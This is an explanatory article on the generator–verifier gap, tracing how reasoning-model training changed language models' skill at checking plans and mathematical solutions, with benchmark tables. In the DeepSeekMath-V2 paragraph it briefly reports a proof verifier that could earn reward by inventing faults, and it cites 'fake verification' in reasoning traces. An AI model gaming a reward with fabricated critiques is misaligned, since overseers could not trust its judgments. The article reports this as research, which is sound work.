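# How reasoning-model training changed judging relative to generating in language models, 2024–2026

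## What do judging and generating mean, and how is each measured?

Generating, or solving, means producing an answer, a plan or a proof. Judging, or verifying, means deciding whether a given answer, plan or proof is correct, or which of two is better. Given a mathematics problem, for example, a language model can generate a solution or judge an existing one. In self-verification, a model judges its own output.

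Developers have wanted good judges for years, partly because a good judge gets better answers out of the same solver. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) trained one model to write solutions and another to score them, then sampled 100 solutions to each problem and kept the highest-scoring one. This method, now known as best-of-N, helps only if judging is in some sense easier than solving. The generator–verifier gap is the difference between how well a model judges solutions to a task and how well it produces them.

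Solving then improved very fast. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model, meaning one that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, up from 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the DeepSeek-R1 model itself and a technical report, and claimed performance on par with o1 (DeepSeek, 2025).

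By late 2026, language models were being used to solve open research problems. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reported that hundreds of long-standing problems had been solved since September. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was judged with Lean, a programming language whose checker tests each logical step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the bodies behind Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof a day after the announcement, although no human yet fully understands it.

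### What a judge has to do

The simplest form of judging is to accept or reject a solution. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a study of self-improvement in language models, used two prompts for this. One showed the model a problem and a solution and asked for a single word, "Correct" or "Incorrect". The other asked for a justification of up to 50 words before the verdict, and told the model to inspect the derivation but to base the verdict on the final answer alone. That last instruction matters because some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, as the 2021 verifier study had found, and benchmarks differ on whether a judge should accept them.

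In first-error identification, the judge must name the earliest wrong step or state that there is none. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by three leading models to recent olympiad-level problems. The researchers used the labels for three tasks: marking every step right or wrong, passing or failing the whole solution (one bad step fails it), and naming the first error. A step that builds on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong.

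Open-ended questions have no correct answer to compare a response with, so judging usually takes the form of pairwise preference, which means choosing the better of two responses. DeepSeek needed such judgments to train R1 on general queries. Its researchers had another model, DeepSeek-V3, compare two responses to the same query four times. They shuffled the order of the responses because judges tend to favour a position, then averaged the verdicts and discarded pairs without a clear winner.

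A judge can also write a critique, which needs separate marks for its verdict and its reasons. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a proof verifier that first lists the faults in a proof and then gives it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier could earn full reward for the right score while inventing the faults, so they trained a second judge to check whether the faults were real.

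Judges also differ in what they receive and what they write. Some receive a reference solution (one known to be correct) along with the solution they assess. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually without writing any reasoning.

### How reasoning training works

The main method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each output and the result of the check is the reward. DeepSeek's researchers describe a version of it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero that they trained by reinforcement learning alone. One training step runs like this:

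1. The model receives 32 questions and writes 16 outputs for each, every one a reasoning trace followed by a final answer.
2. A program checks each output. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one; in programming it runs the code against test cases. A further reward covers the required format.
3. For each question, the training algorithm takes the mean and the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. An output's "advantage" is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation.
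4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so, within limits that keep any single update small.

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are right, a right output scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and all have the correct format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Over 10,400 such training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

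The reward never scores a judgment, although the reasoning traces contain them. For example, an intermediate version of R1-Zero, halfway through an equation with nested square roots, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back over its steps. But the whole output shares one advantage, so training reinforces even a mistaken or useless re-check when the final answer is right, and discourages a correct one when the model spots an error but fails to fix it. The full DeepSeek-R1 went through further stages in which learned reward models scored helpfulness and safety on general queries, but those also scored the model's own responses, not its judgments of other responses.

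RLVR does not require this choice. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same algorithm with a different input and reward. The model reads a problem with one of its own solutions and gives a verdict, which a program compares with the known label. The training data had to contain equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, since a model's own attempts are mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later.

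### Two expectations

There is reason to expect reasoning models to judge much better than their predecessors. A judge can use a long reasoning trace to solve the problem itself and compare answers, or to check someone else's work line by line. A model that solves 74% of AIME problems will have the right answer to compare with far more often than one that solves 12%. These models may also learn to check work as part of their training. OpenAI wrote that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes", and DeepSeek's researchers saw verification and reflection appear in R1-Zero's traces without having taught either. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argue that solving a hard problem takes exploration and checking that textbooks leave out, and that o1-style models carry out this search inside a single trace. If they are right, the models practise judging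 whenever they solve hard problems.

This argument is strongest when there is a short answer to compare. It is weaker for proofs, because having one correct proof does not show whether a quite different proof is sound.

There is also reason to expect the opposite, because training rewards correct answers, and a model can reach one through flawed logic or errors that happen to cancel out. Shao and colleagues write that models trained this way often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious logical flaws. They make this claim in their introduction to motivate building a separate verifier, and give no measurement for it there. Chen and colleagues cite analyses in which most of the apparent checking in reasoning traces was "fake verification", with little effect on the final answer. On this view, when a model writes "wait", it may be following a stylistic habit as much as checking its work.

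*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a reward model built from a language model's own probabilities can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones while its chance of producing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor. A chance that began near zero can therefore stay near zero. The paper's example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to its start. It is easy to check whether a proposed route qualifies but hard to find one that does. The proof means we can't assume that judging and generating must improve together, but it doesn't show that a good solver can be a poor judge, which is what the pessimists need to show.

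Judging is not always easier than generating. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of factual questions, cites earlier work that found no gap between the two for Qwen-2 models on the Natural Questions benchmark, and other work in which models were better at generating than judging. It calls for a taxonomy of gaps, because the mechanism may differ between classes of task. Both expectations could therefore be right on different tasks, especially if the gains in solving are mostly on tasks that a program can check.

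### Scoring a judge

Two rates describe an accept-or-reject judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct items that it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect items that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is their ordinary mean. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR), which is low when either rate is low. (The more familiar F1 score combines TPR with precision, the share of accepted items that are in fact correct, so the two are not interchangeable.)

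A lenient judge with a TPR of 90 and a TNR of 30 would have a balanced accuracy of 60, which sounds passable. Its balanced F1 would be 2 × 90 × 30 / 120 = 45, below the 50 that a coin flip would score. The lower figure seems a fairer description of a judge that accepts seven errors in ten. Pandit and colleagues found that weak judges typically fail through this kind of leniency. On their step-marking task, GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, had a balanced accuracy of 56 and a balanced F1 of 25. Together, these figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones.

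Raw accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, doesn't show any of this and depends heavily on the mix of correct and incorrect items. In the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, so a judge that rejected all 72 without reading them would have a raw accuracy of 94%. The table gives the arithmetic for some hypothetical judges.

| Judge | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 | Raw accuracy, 10% of items correct | Raw accuracy, 90% of items correct |
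|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Lenient | 90 | 30 | 60 | 45 | 36 | 84 |
| Less lenient | 90 | 60 | 75 | 72 | 63 | 87 |

The lenient judge's accuracy rises from 36% to 84% without any change in the judge, because the solver whose work it reads got better. Anyone who tracked self-verification by raw accuracy while solving improved quickly could mistake better solving for better judging.

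### Comparing a gain in judging with a gain in solving

Random guessing gets half of all yes/no judgments right, but it solves almost no hard problems. An AIME answer, for example, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right about once in a thousand tries. A ten-point gain in judging accuracy is therefore not equivalent to a ten-point gain in problem-solving accuracy.

Suppose training raises a model's success rate on some hard problems from 20% to 60%, and its balanced accuracy in judging solutions to them from 60% to 80%. The raw gain is 40 points for solving and 20 for judging, but chance is near zero for solving and 50% for judging. To adjust for this, we can subtract chance from each score and divide by the difference between a perfect score and chance. Solving still goes from 20% to 60%, and judging now does too, from (60 − 50) / 50 = 20% to (80 − 50) / 50 = 60%.

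The correction is rough. It suits balanced accuracy but not balanced F1, which does not change in proportion. Between the last two rows of the table, the same improvement raises balanced accuracy by 15 points and balanced F1 by 27. First-error identification has a different chance score, since a judge that picks at random among ten steps and "no error" is right about 9% of the time. No formula corrects for which model made the mistakes the judge reads. All three judges whose self-verification Pandit and colleagues studied caught errors more easily in the weakest solver's work, so a benchmark of old models' mistakes may overstate how well a judge catches new models' mistakes.

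Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three models judge its own solutions, then compared the share of steps it had written correctly with the share it labelled correctly. The labelling share was higher on nearly every problem, so they conclude that verifying tends to be easier than generating. The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because both shares would be equal for a model that called all of its own steps correct without judging anything. A higher labelling share means only that the model flagged more incorrect steps than correct ones.

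A cleaner way is to measure both skills by the share of problems solved. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines generation accuracy as the chance that a single answer is right, and verification accuracy as the chance that the answer a judge picks from *n* candidates is right. The gap is verification accuracy minus generation accuracy. OpenAI's AIME figures can be compared in this way: o1 scored 74% with one answer, 83% with the most common answer among 64, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000. But choosing the most common answer only requires counting answers, not reading solutions, and the paper still treats it as verification. A model that solves 98% of a benchmark at the first attempt can also have a gap of at most 2 points, even with a perfect judge, so a gap that narrows as solving improves doesn't show that judging has got worse.

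## Did reasoning models get better at checking plans?

Planning is a convenient place to start because a short program can verify whether a plan works, so researchers can score a model's verdicts without paying experts to label the plans.

### How a program checks a plan

A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a set of allowed actions and a goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The usual toy example is Blocksworld, in which one hand moves coloured blocks around a table, one at a time, and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests for language models, give a problem in which the blue block sits on the orange block and the goal is to have the orange block on the blue one. Four actions solve it:

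1. Unstack the blue block from the orange one. The hand must be empty and the blue block clear.
2. Put the blue block down. The hand must be holding it.
3. Pick up the orange block. The hand must be empty, and the orange block must be clear and on the table.
4. Stack the orange block on the blue one. The hand must be holding the orange block, and the blue block must be clear.

A validating program stores the current state *s* as a set of facts. For each action *a*, it checks that *s* contains all of the action's preconditions, the facts that must be true before the action can be taken. It then removes the facts that the action makes false and adds those it makes true, so the next state is (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). After the last action, it checks that the final state contains every fact in the goal. If the plan skips step 2, the program stops at "pick up the orange block" because the hand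 is still full. If the plan skips step 4, every action is legal but the goal isn't reached. The validator in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) also checks that each action is written in the right form.

All this takes a single pass through the plan, whereas finding a plan can mean searching through a huge number of sequences.

### GPT-4 as its own checker

Checking is not necessarily easier than generating for a language model. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, argue that the difference in difficulty between the two tasks should hardly matter if a model works by something like approximate retrieval of text it has seen. They tested this on GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model. GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged it in a separate query. If it accepted the solution, the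 loop stopped. Otherwise, they added its criticism and all the earlier attempts to the prompt and it tried again, for up to 15 rounds.

They ran 100 problems in each of four domains. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. The other two were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules under misleading names. For example, an action called "succumb" might require a fact called "pain". They separately measured GPT-4's verdicts on at least 500 proposed solutions per domain. The first three columns of figures below describe those verdicts, and the last three give the share of problems solved, all in percentages.

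| Domain | TPR | TNR | Raw accuracy | Solved: first answer | Solved: GPT-4 checking | Solved: external checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 79.3 | 89.6 | 87.0 | 5 | 3 | 38 |
| Graph colouring | 4.2 | 93.5 | 72.4 | 16 | 2 | 37 |
| Blocksworld | 84.5 | 81.4 | 71.8 | 40 | 55 | 87 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2.9 | 99.5 | 79.6 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

GPT-4's worst failures here were false rejections. It turned down 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery plans, the reverse of the leniency that Pandit and colleagues found in weak judges of mathematics. Raw accuracy hides this because most of the proposed solutions were wrong. In plain Blocksworld, GPT-4 was a fair judge, and checking its own plans raised its score from 40% to 55%, an exception to the "performance collapse" that Stechly and colleagues describe. (Their raw accuracy for Blocksworld also doesn't fit their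 own counts. With 64 false acceptances and 24 false rejections among 500 plans, it should be 82.4%.)

The last column gives the scores when a sound checker (a program whose verdicts are always right) replaced GPT-4's judgment and reported the first error in each failed attempt. Scores rose in every domain. Much of the gain came from the verdicts alone. When the researchers dropped all feedback and repeated the original prompt until the checker accepted an answer, the model solved 42% of the Game of 24 problems, 44% of the colouring problems, 72% of the Blocksworld problems and 14% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems within 25 attempts. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of criticism matters little, although in Blocksworld the model solved 87% of problems when told the first error and 60% when told only that its answer was wrong.

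In PlanBench's verification task, a model must judge whether a plan is valid. If it rejects the plan, it must also name either the first illegal action and a missing precondition, or a goal condition that the plan fails to meet. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 got 58.6% of these verification problems right and wrote valid plans for 34.3% of problems. So before o1, GPT-4 already checked plans better than it wrote them in the familiar version of the domain, but its checking failed almost completely in the renamed version.

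### o1 as a planner

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested o1-preview and o1-mini about a week after OpenAI released them as the first versions of o1. o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On the Mystery version, o1-preview solved 52.8%, while no earlier model had reached 5%. The researchers then replaced the names with random strings, in case the Mystery wording had leaked into the training data, and o1-preview's score fell to 37.3%.

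These are large gains, but the three versions are logically the same, and the conventional planner Fast Downward solved every problem in all three, averaging about a quarter of a second per problem. On plain Blocksworld, o1-preview took 40 seconds on average and cost $42.12 per 100 problems, about 65 times as much as GPT-4o. On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28. Some of that drop may come from a limit on how much reasoning it can do, since its use of reasoning tokens levelled off as plans grew longer.

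None of these scores measures how well a model checks plans. o1-preview may well have checked draft plans in its hidden reasoning trace, but a valid final plan doesn't show whether it did, or whether it would recognise an invalid plan written by someone else.

Pairing o1 with an external verifier provides slightly more evidence. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that returns a plan only after the verifier passes it. The journal version, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), reports that compound systems improved o1's performance further. The improvement suggests that o1 alone was returning invalid plans when it could have found valid ones. It doesn't show how often o1 would have rejected those plans if asked to judge them, because the verifier also gives the solver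 more attempts, and extra attempts accounted for much of the gain with GPT-4.

### Declaring a problem impossible

A model that answers "no plan exists" is judging the problem rather than a plan. In their first o1 study, Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 of the small Blocksworld problems unsolvable by adding one more "this block on that block" condition to each goal.

On the plain version, o1-preview correctly called 27% of these problems impossible. For another 19%, it returned an empty plan with no explanation, which the researchers counted as wrong because an empty plan is correct only when the goal already holds. For the remaining 54%, it wrote a full plan that could not work. It never called a solvable problem impossible. Earlier models had generally not declared any problem impossible, so this is a modest improvement in judging.

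o1-preview did worse on the version with random strings. It called 16% of the 100 unsolvable problems impossible, but also 11.5% of the 600 solvable ones. With so few unsolvable problems, that 4.5-point difference could easily be chance, so its claims of impossibility were almost no evidence that a problem was unsolvable.

Recognizing that a goal is impossible is generally far harder than validating a plan, because it requires ruling out every possible sequence of actions instead of following one. But in Blocksworld, any physically possible arrangement of the blocks can be reached from any other, so an impossible goal has to contradict itself, for instance by requiring one block to rest directly on two others. A careful reader could spot such a contradiction without any search, which makes 27% look poor.

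### Asking models directly

Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *ACPBench*, did ask models to validate plans, as one of seven reasoning tasks across 13 planning domains. In the multiple-choice form, the model reads a problem and a sequence of actions and picks one of four descriptions:

- the sequence contains a malformed action;
- the actions are well formed, but one of them is illegal when its turn comes;
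- every action is legal, but the sequence misses the goal;
- the sequence is a valid plan.

Each yes/no question covers one of these properties. The researchers made the faulty sequences by altering correct plans, for example by replacing the ending with random legal moves, so the errors did not come from a model's own planning.

The table shows these validation scores next to the same models' scores for writing Blocksworld plans in the first o1 study. In each validation column, the first figure is for the question alone, and the second is for a prompt with two worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. Guessing would score 50% on yes/no questions and 25% on multiple choice.

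| Model | Writes a valid Blocksworld plan (%) | Validation, yes/no (%) | Validation, multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.8 | 54.6 / 67.7 | 21.5 / 46.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 56.2 / 61.5 | 37.7 / 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6 | 84.5 / 77.2 | 50.0 / 62.9 |
| o1-mini | 56.6 | 83.1 / 81.5 | 54.6 / 56.2 |
| o1-preview | 97.8 | 88.5 / 90.0 | 70.8 / 63.1 |

Both o1 models validated plans better than OpenAI's earlier models with either prompt, and the gain on yes/no questions was large. With worked examples, o1-preview also beat the best earlier model, Llama 3 70B, by 90.0% to 78.6%. With the bare question, it led Llama 3.1 405B by only 4 points, which is too small a lead to mean much on about 130 questions. Kokel and colleagues conclude that o1 made no notable progress on yes/no questions, but their conclusion covers all seven tasks and compares o1 with the best earlier models.

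o1-preview's results were weaker on multiple-choice questions. It beat Llama 3.1 405B by 21 points without worked examples, but only tied with it when both models had them. The comparison also favours o1-preview, because the researchers capped the other models at 1,024 tokens per answer, while o1-preview used an average of 5,705 on these questions.

Validation was o1-preview's weakest multiple-choice task under both prompts, although it scored 95% or more when asked which single action was possible in a given state. This may be because small errors add up over the steps of a plan. A judge that is right about each step 97% of the time judges all ten steps of a plan correctly only 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰).

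Whether checking improved as much as planning between GPT-4o and o1-preview depends heavily on the question format. The share of Blocksworld problems solved rose by 62 points. After a correction for guessing, yes/no validation rose by a similar amount, 65 points with the bare question and 57 with worked examples, while multiple-choice validation rose by 44 and 12 points respectively. The comparison is loose because the planning scores come from one domain and the validation scores from 13. Llama 3.1 405B, which is not a reasoning model, and o1-mini scored close to each other both at writing Blocksworld plans and at validating. This would fit the view that checking depends on general planning ability, however a model acquired it, but five models are too few to establish this.

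One result in the same study does separate the two skills, because training made a small model a passable checker of plans but left it a very weak planner. Kokel and colleagues trained Granite-code 8B on examples of the seven tasks from eight of the domains. In the five held-out domains, its yes/no validation score rose from 46% to 80%. On PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems, the number it solved rose from 24 to 44.

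### Newer models

There are few paired scores for planning and checking, and the ones above cover only two reasoning models, both from September 2024. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) later made their questions harder in *ACPBench Hard* by removing the answer options, so models have to write their answers and a program checks them. With a few exceptions, the language models they tested scored below 65%, and many failures were basic, such as not correctly listing the actions a state allows. Those results combine all the tasks, so they provide little evidence about validation in particular. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses the same benchmark to compare direct answers with thinking-mode answers from Qwen, Gemma and Granite models. This comparison tests the effect of thinking before answering, not the effect of reasoning training.

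In most recent work on planning, models write plans but are not asked to check them. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) makes a strong claim about generation in its title, but the researchers used VAL, a standard validation program, to check every plan and discarded those that failed. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) also relies on formal validation, across 1,800 runs. In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on more realistic problems, such as staff rotas and travel routes, and found that even the strongest often failed to produce a complete solution when many constraints interacted. The neglect of checking is understandable, because a free program can already check Blocksworld plans perfectly.

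## Can reasoning models find the wrong step in a mathematical solution?

A short program can check a plan but can't find the faulty line in a solution written in ordinary mathematical prose, so researchers have to pay experts to find the errors before they can score a judge. Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks of this kind. On both, the best reasoning models find errors far more reliably than chat models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to reason at length.

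### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions. Experts marked the first error in each, or recorded that there was none. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions to problems from four existing sets: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both olympiad-level).

At least three experts with doctoral-level mathematics read each solution. Unlike the models, the experts had a reference solution, because some of them hesitated over olympiad problems without one. When the first three experts disagreed, up to two more joined, and the researchers discarded any solution on which no three gave the same answer. They discarded about 30% of the solutions. Those may well have been the hardest to judge, so scores on the rest could be slightly inflated.

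One problem is to find a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°, then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to get 28°. The correct identity is cos θ = −cos(180° − θ), and the right answer is 152. A judge gets credit only for naming the step with the false identity. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, found it by trying θ = 30° and seeing that cos 150° is the negative of cos 30°, not equal to it.

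The experts labelled only the first error because it is debatable whether the steps after it count as correct. If a solution miscalculates *x* as 2 instead of 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still produce a wrong answer.

The benchmark's F1 score is a stricter version of balanced F1 that credits a judge for a faulty solution only if it identifies the exact step that is wrong. Random guessing would therefore score well below 50.

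A judge can't do well on the harder sets just by solving the problem and comparing answers. The experts found an error in 3.5% of GSM8K solutions with the right final answer, and the share was 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

### The scores in late 2024

The table gives some of the scores from the original study. The last two columns show the two shares used to calculate the F1 score on Omni-MATH, the hardest set for most of the judges.

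| Judge | Kind | F1, average of four sets | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | First errors found (%) | Correct solutions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 31.5 | 47.9 | 23.8 | 14.2 | 73.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 42.1 | 70.8 | 21.0 | 14.0 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 29.8 | 86.3 |
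| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Chat | 58.0 | 82.9 | 43.0 | 28.2 | 90.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Chat | 61.2 | 76.2 | 52.2 | 36.6 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 61.9 | 79.2 | 53.5 | 45.2 | 65.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning | 71.5 | 88.0 | 61.3 | 55.7 | 68.0 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 87.9 | 93.2 | 82.4 | 74.8 | 91.7 |

o1-mini beat GPT-4o by 26 points on average. It both found more errors and accepted more of the correct solutions, so it was not simply a more suspicious judge.

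o1-mini must also have done more than compare final answers. Of the 759 faulty Omni-MATH solutions, 500 had a wrong final answer and 259 had a right one. A judge that objected only to wrong answers could find the first error in at most 66% of the faulty solutions, even if it always picked the right step. o1-mini found the first error in 74.8% of them, including at least 68 solutions that ended with the right answer.

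The result for QwQ-32B-Preview is less reliable. Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight attempts for QwQ and the open chat models, but gave GPT-4o and o1-mini one attempt each. With one attempt, QwQ's average drops to about 49, below GPT-4o's 61.9 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's 58.5, also with one attempt. In the single-attempt setting, QwQ accepted only 32% of the correct solutions on OlympiadBench. The evidence that reasoning training had improved error-finding therefore came mostly from o1-mini, whose size and training data OpenAI has not published.

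Most of the process reward models did worse than the best chat models. Zheng and colleagues blame how developers labelled the training data. Math-Shepherd's training labels, for instance, were estimates of how often a step leads to the right final answer. Such estimates depend on which model continues the solution, and they reward wrong steps that happen to lead to the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which the researchers trained on human labels, did best of these models. Good labels still seem to matter. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a comparison of newer training methods, the strongest process reward model overall on ProcessBench is the older Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had large-scale step-by-step supervision.

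### Two Qwen models of the same size

GPT-4o and o1-mini may differ in many ways besides reasoning training, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two more closely matched models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is a chat model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is the same size and from the same family, but DeepSeek trained it to imitate the output of its reasoning model R1. Each judge read the whole solution once, wrote out its reasoning and named the first wrong step.

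| ProcessBench set | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (F1) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (F1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.8 | 83.9 | 20.1 |
| MATH | 47.5 | 78.1 | 30.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.9 | 72.4 | 36.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 32.7 | 67.7 | 35.0 |
| Average | 45.0 | 75.5 | 30.5 |

The better judge came from the same family as the other model, was no larger, and got no extra attempts. It also beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is more than twice its size and scored 61.2 using eight votes. Neither model had special training as a judge.

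Comparing this pair doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning at length, because the distilled model may also have gained mathematical knowledge by imitating R1, a far larger model. The comparison also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, since the distilled model only imitated a model trained that way.

Reasoning models also use more computation when judging, because they write much longer traces before they answer. This probably explains a good part of the gap. When Kim and colleagues had the chat model judge each step in a separate query, its score rose from 45.0 to 60.0, about half the distance to the distilled model's score. The comparison also lacks solving scores for the two models, so it does not show whether judging improved more or less than solving.

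Two other models of this size show how much the particular training matters. In the same one-pass test, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 50.9, barely better than the chat model, while its successor, QwQ-32B, scored 74.5. Based on patterns in the judges' traces, Kim and colleagues speculate that reasoning models judge well because they reuse problem-solving habits, such as looking for edge cases and rechecking earlier conclusions.

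### Hard2Verify

ProcessBench solutions come from models that were weak by 2025 standards, and only about 10% of the solutions answer open-ended questions. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify in October 2025 to test judges on stronger solutions. Its 80 problems come from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions, and 78.5% of these answer open-ended questions, which makes it harder for a judge to succeed by remembering or computing a final answer.

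Labelling the 1,860 steps took over 500 hours. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. A solution took 90 minutes to grade on average, and three rounds of review followed. Annotators counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier result that the solution never properly justified. They marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong. The response-level scores imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout.

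The table shows results for ten of the 29 judges. The first three columns of figures are for marking every step right or wrong, and the last is for naming the first error. Every reasoning model ran at its highest effort setting.

| Judge | Kind | Correct steps accepted (TPR) | Wrong steps rejected (TNR) | All steps, balanced F1 | First error, balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Chat | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 2.5 |
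| GPT-4.1 | Chat | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Chat | 96.8 | 15.3 | 26.4 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 90.3 | 47.6 | 62.3 | 45.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Reasoning | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 95.1 | 62.3 | 75.3 | 57.3 |
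| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 69.7 |

OpenAI released both GPT-4.1 and o3 in April 2025, yet they scored 24.7 and 75.3, so the gap is not only due to newer models being better. After the correction for guessing described earlier, balanced accuracy is 12% for GPT-4.1, 38% for DeepSeek-R1, 57% for o3 and 73% for GPT-5. Not every reasoning model outscored every chat model. GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with a thinking mode, scored only 29.4 in balanced F1, while the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 47.6, well above the 72-billion-parameter version.

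Good scores on ProcessBench did not carry over. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 there to 37.3 on the same task, naming the first error. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fell from 58.0 to 2.5, which means that it located the error in about 2 of the 158 faulty solutions. The fall for the process reward model is striking because Pandit and colleagues tuned its threshold for rejecting a step on half of Hard2Verify's own solutions. (Its published rates fit a test on the other half, with only 18 correct solutions, so the 37.3 is not precise.)

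Between the benchmarks, the problems got harder, the solvers got better, the questions became more open and the labels became stricter. Difficulty explains some of the fall in scores, since the same model had already dropped from 87.3 on GSM8K to 71.1 on Omni-MATH. Open questions may explain more, because many process reward models learn whether a step could lead to the right final answer, which is weak evidence that a step in a proof is sound.

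### Why weak judges fail

GPT-4.1's leniency is typical of the weak judges. Nearly all the prompted models accepted around 90% or more of the correct steps, but the share of wrong steps they caught ranged from 10% to 79%. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when they had different models judge whole solutions from Hard2Verify and two other collections.

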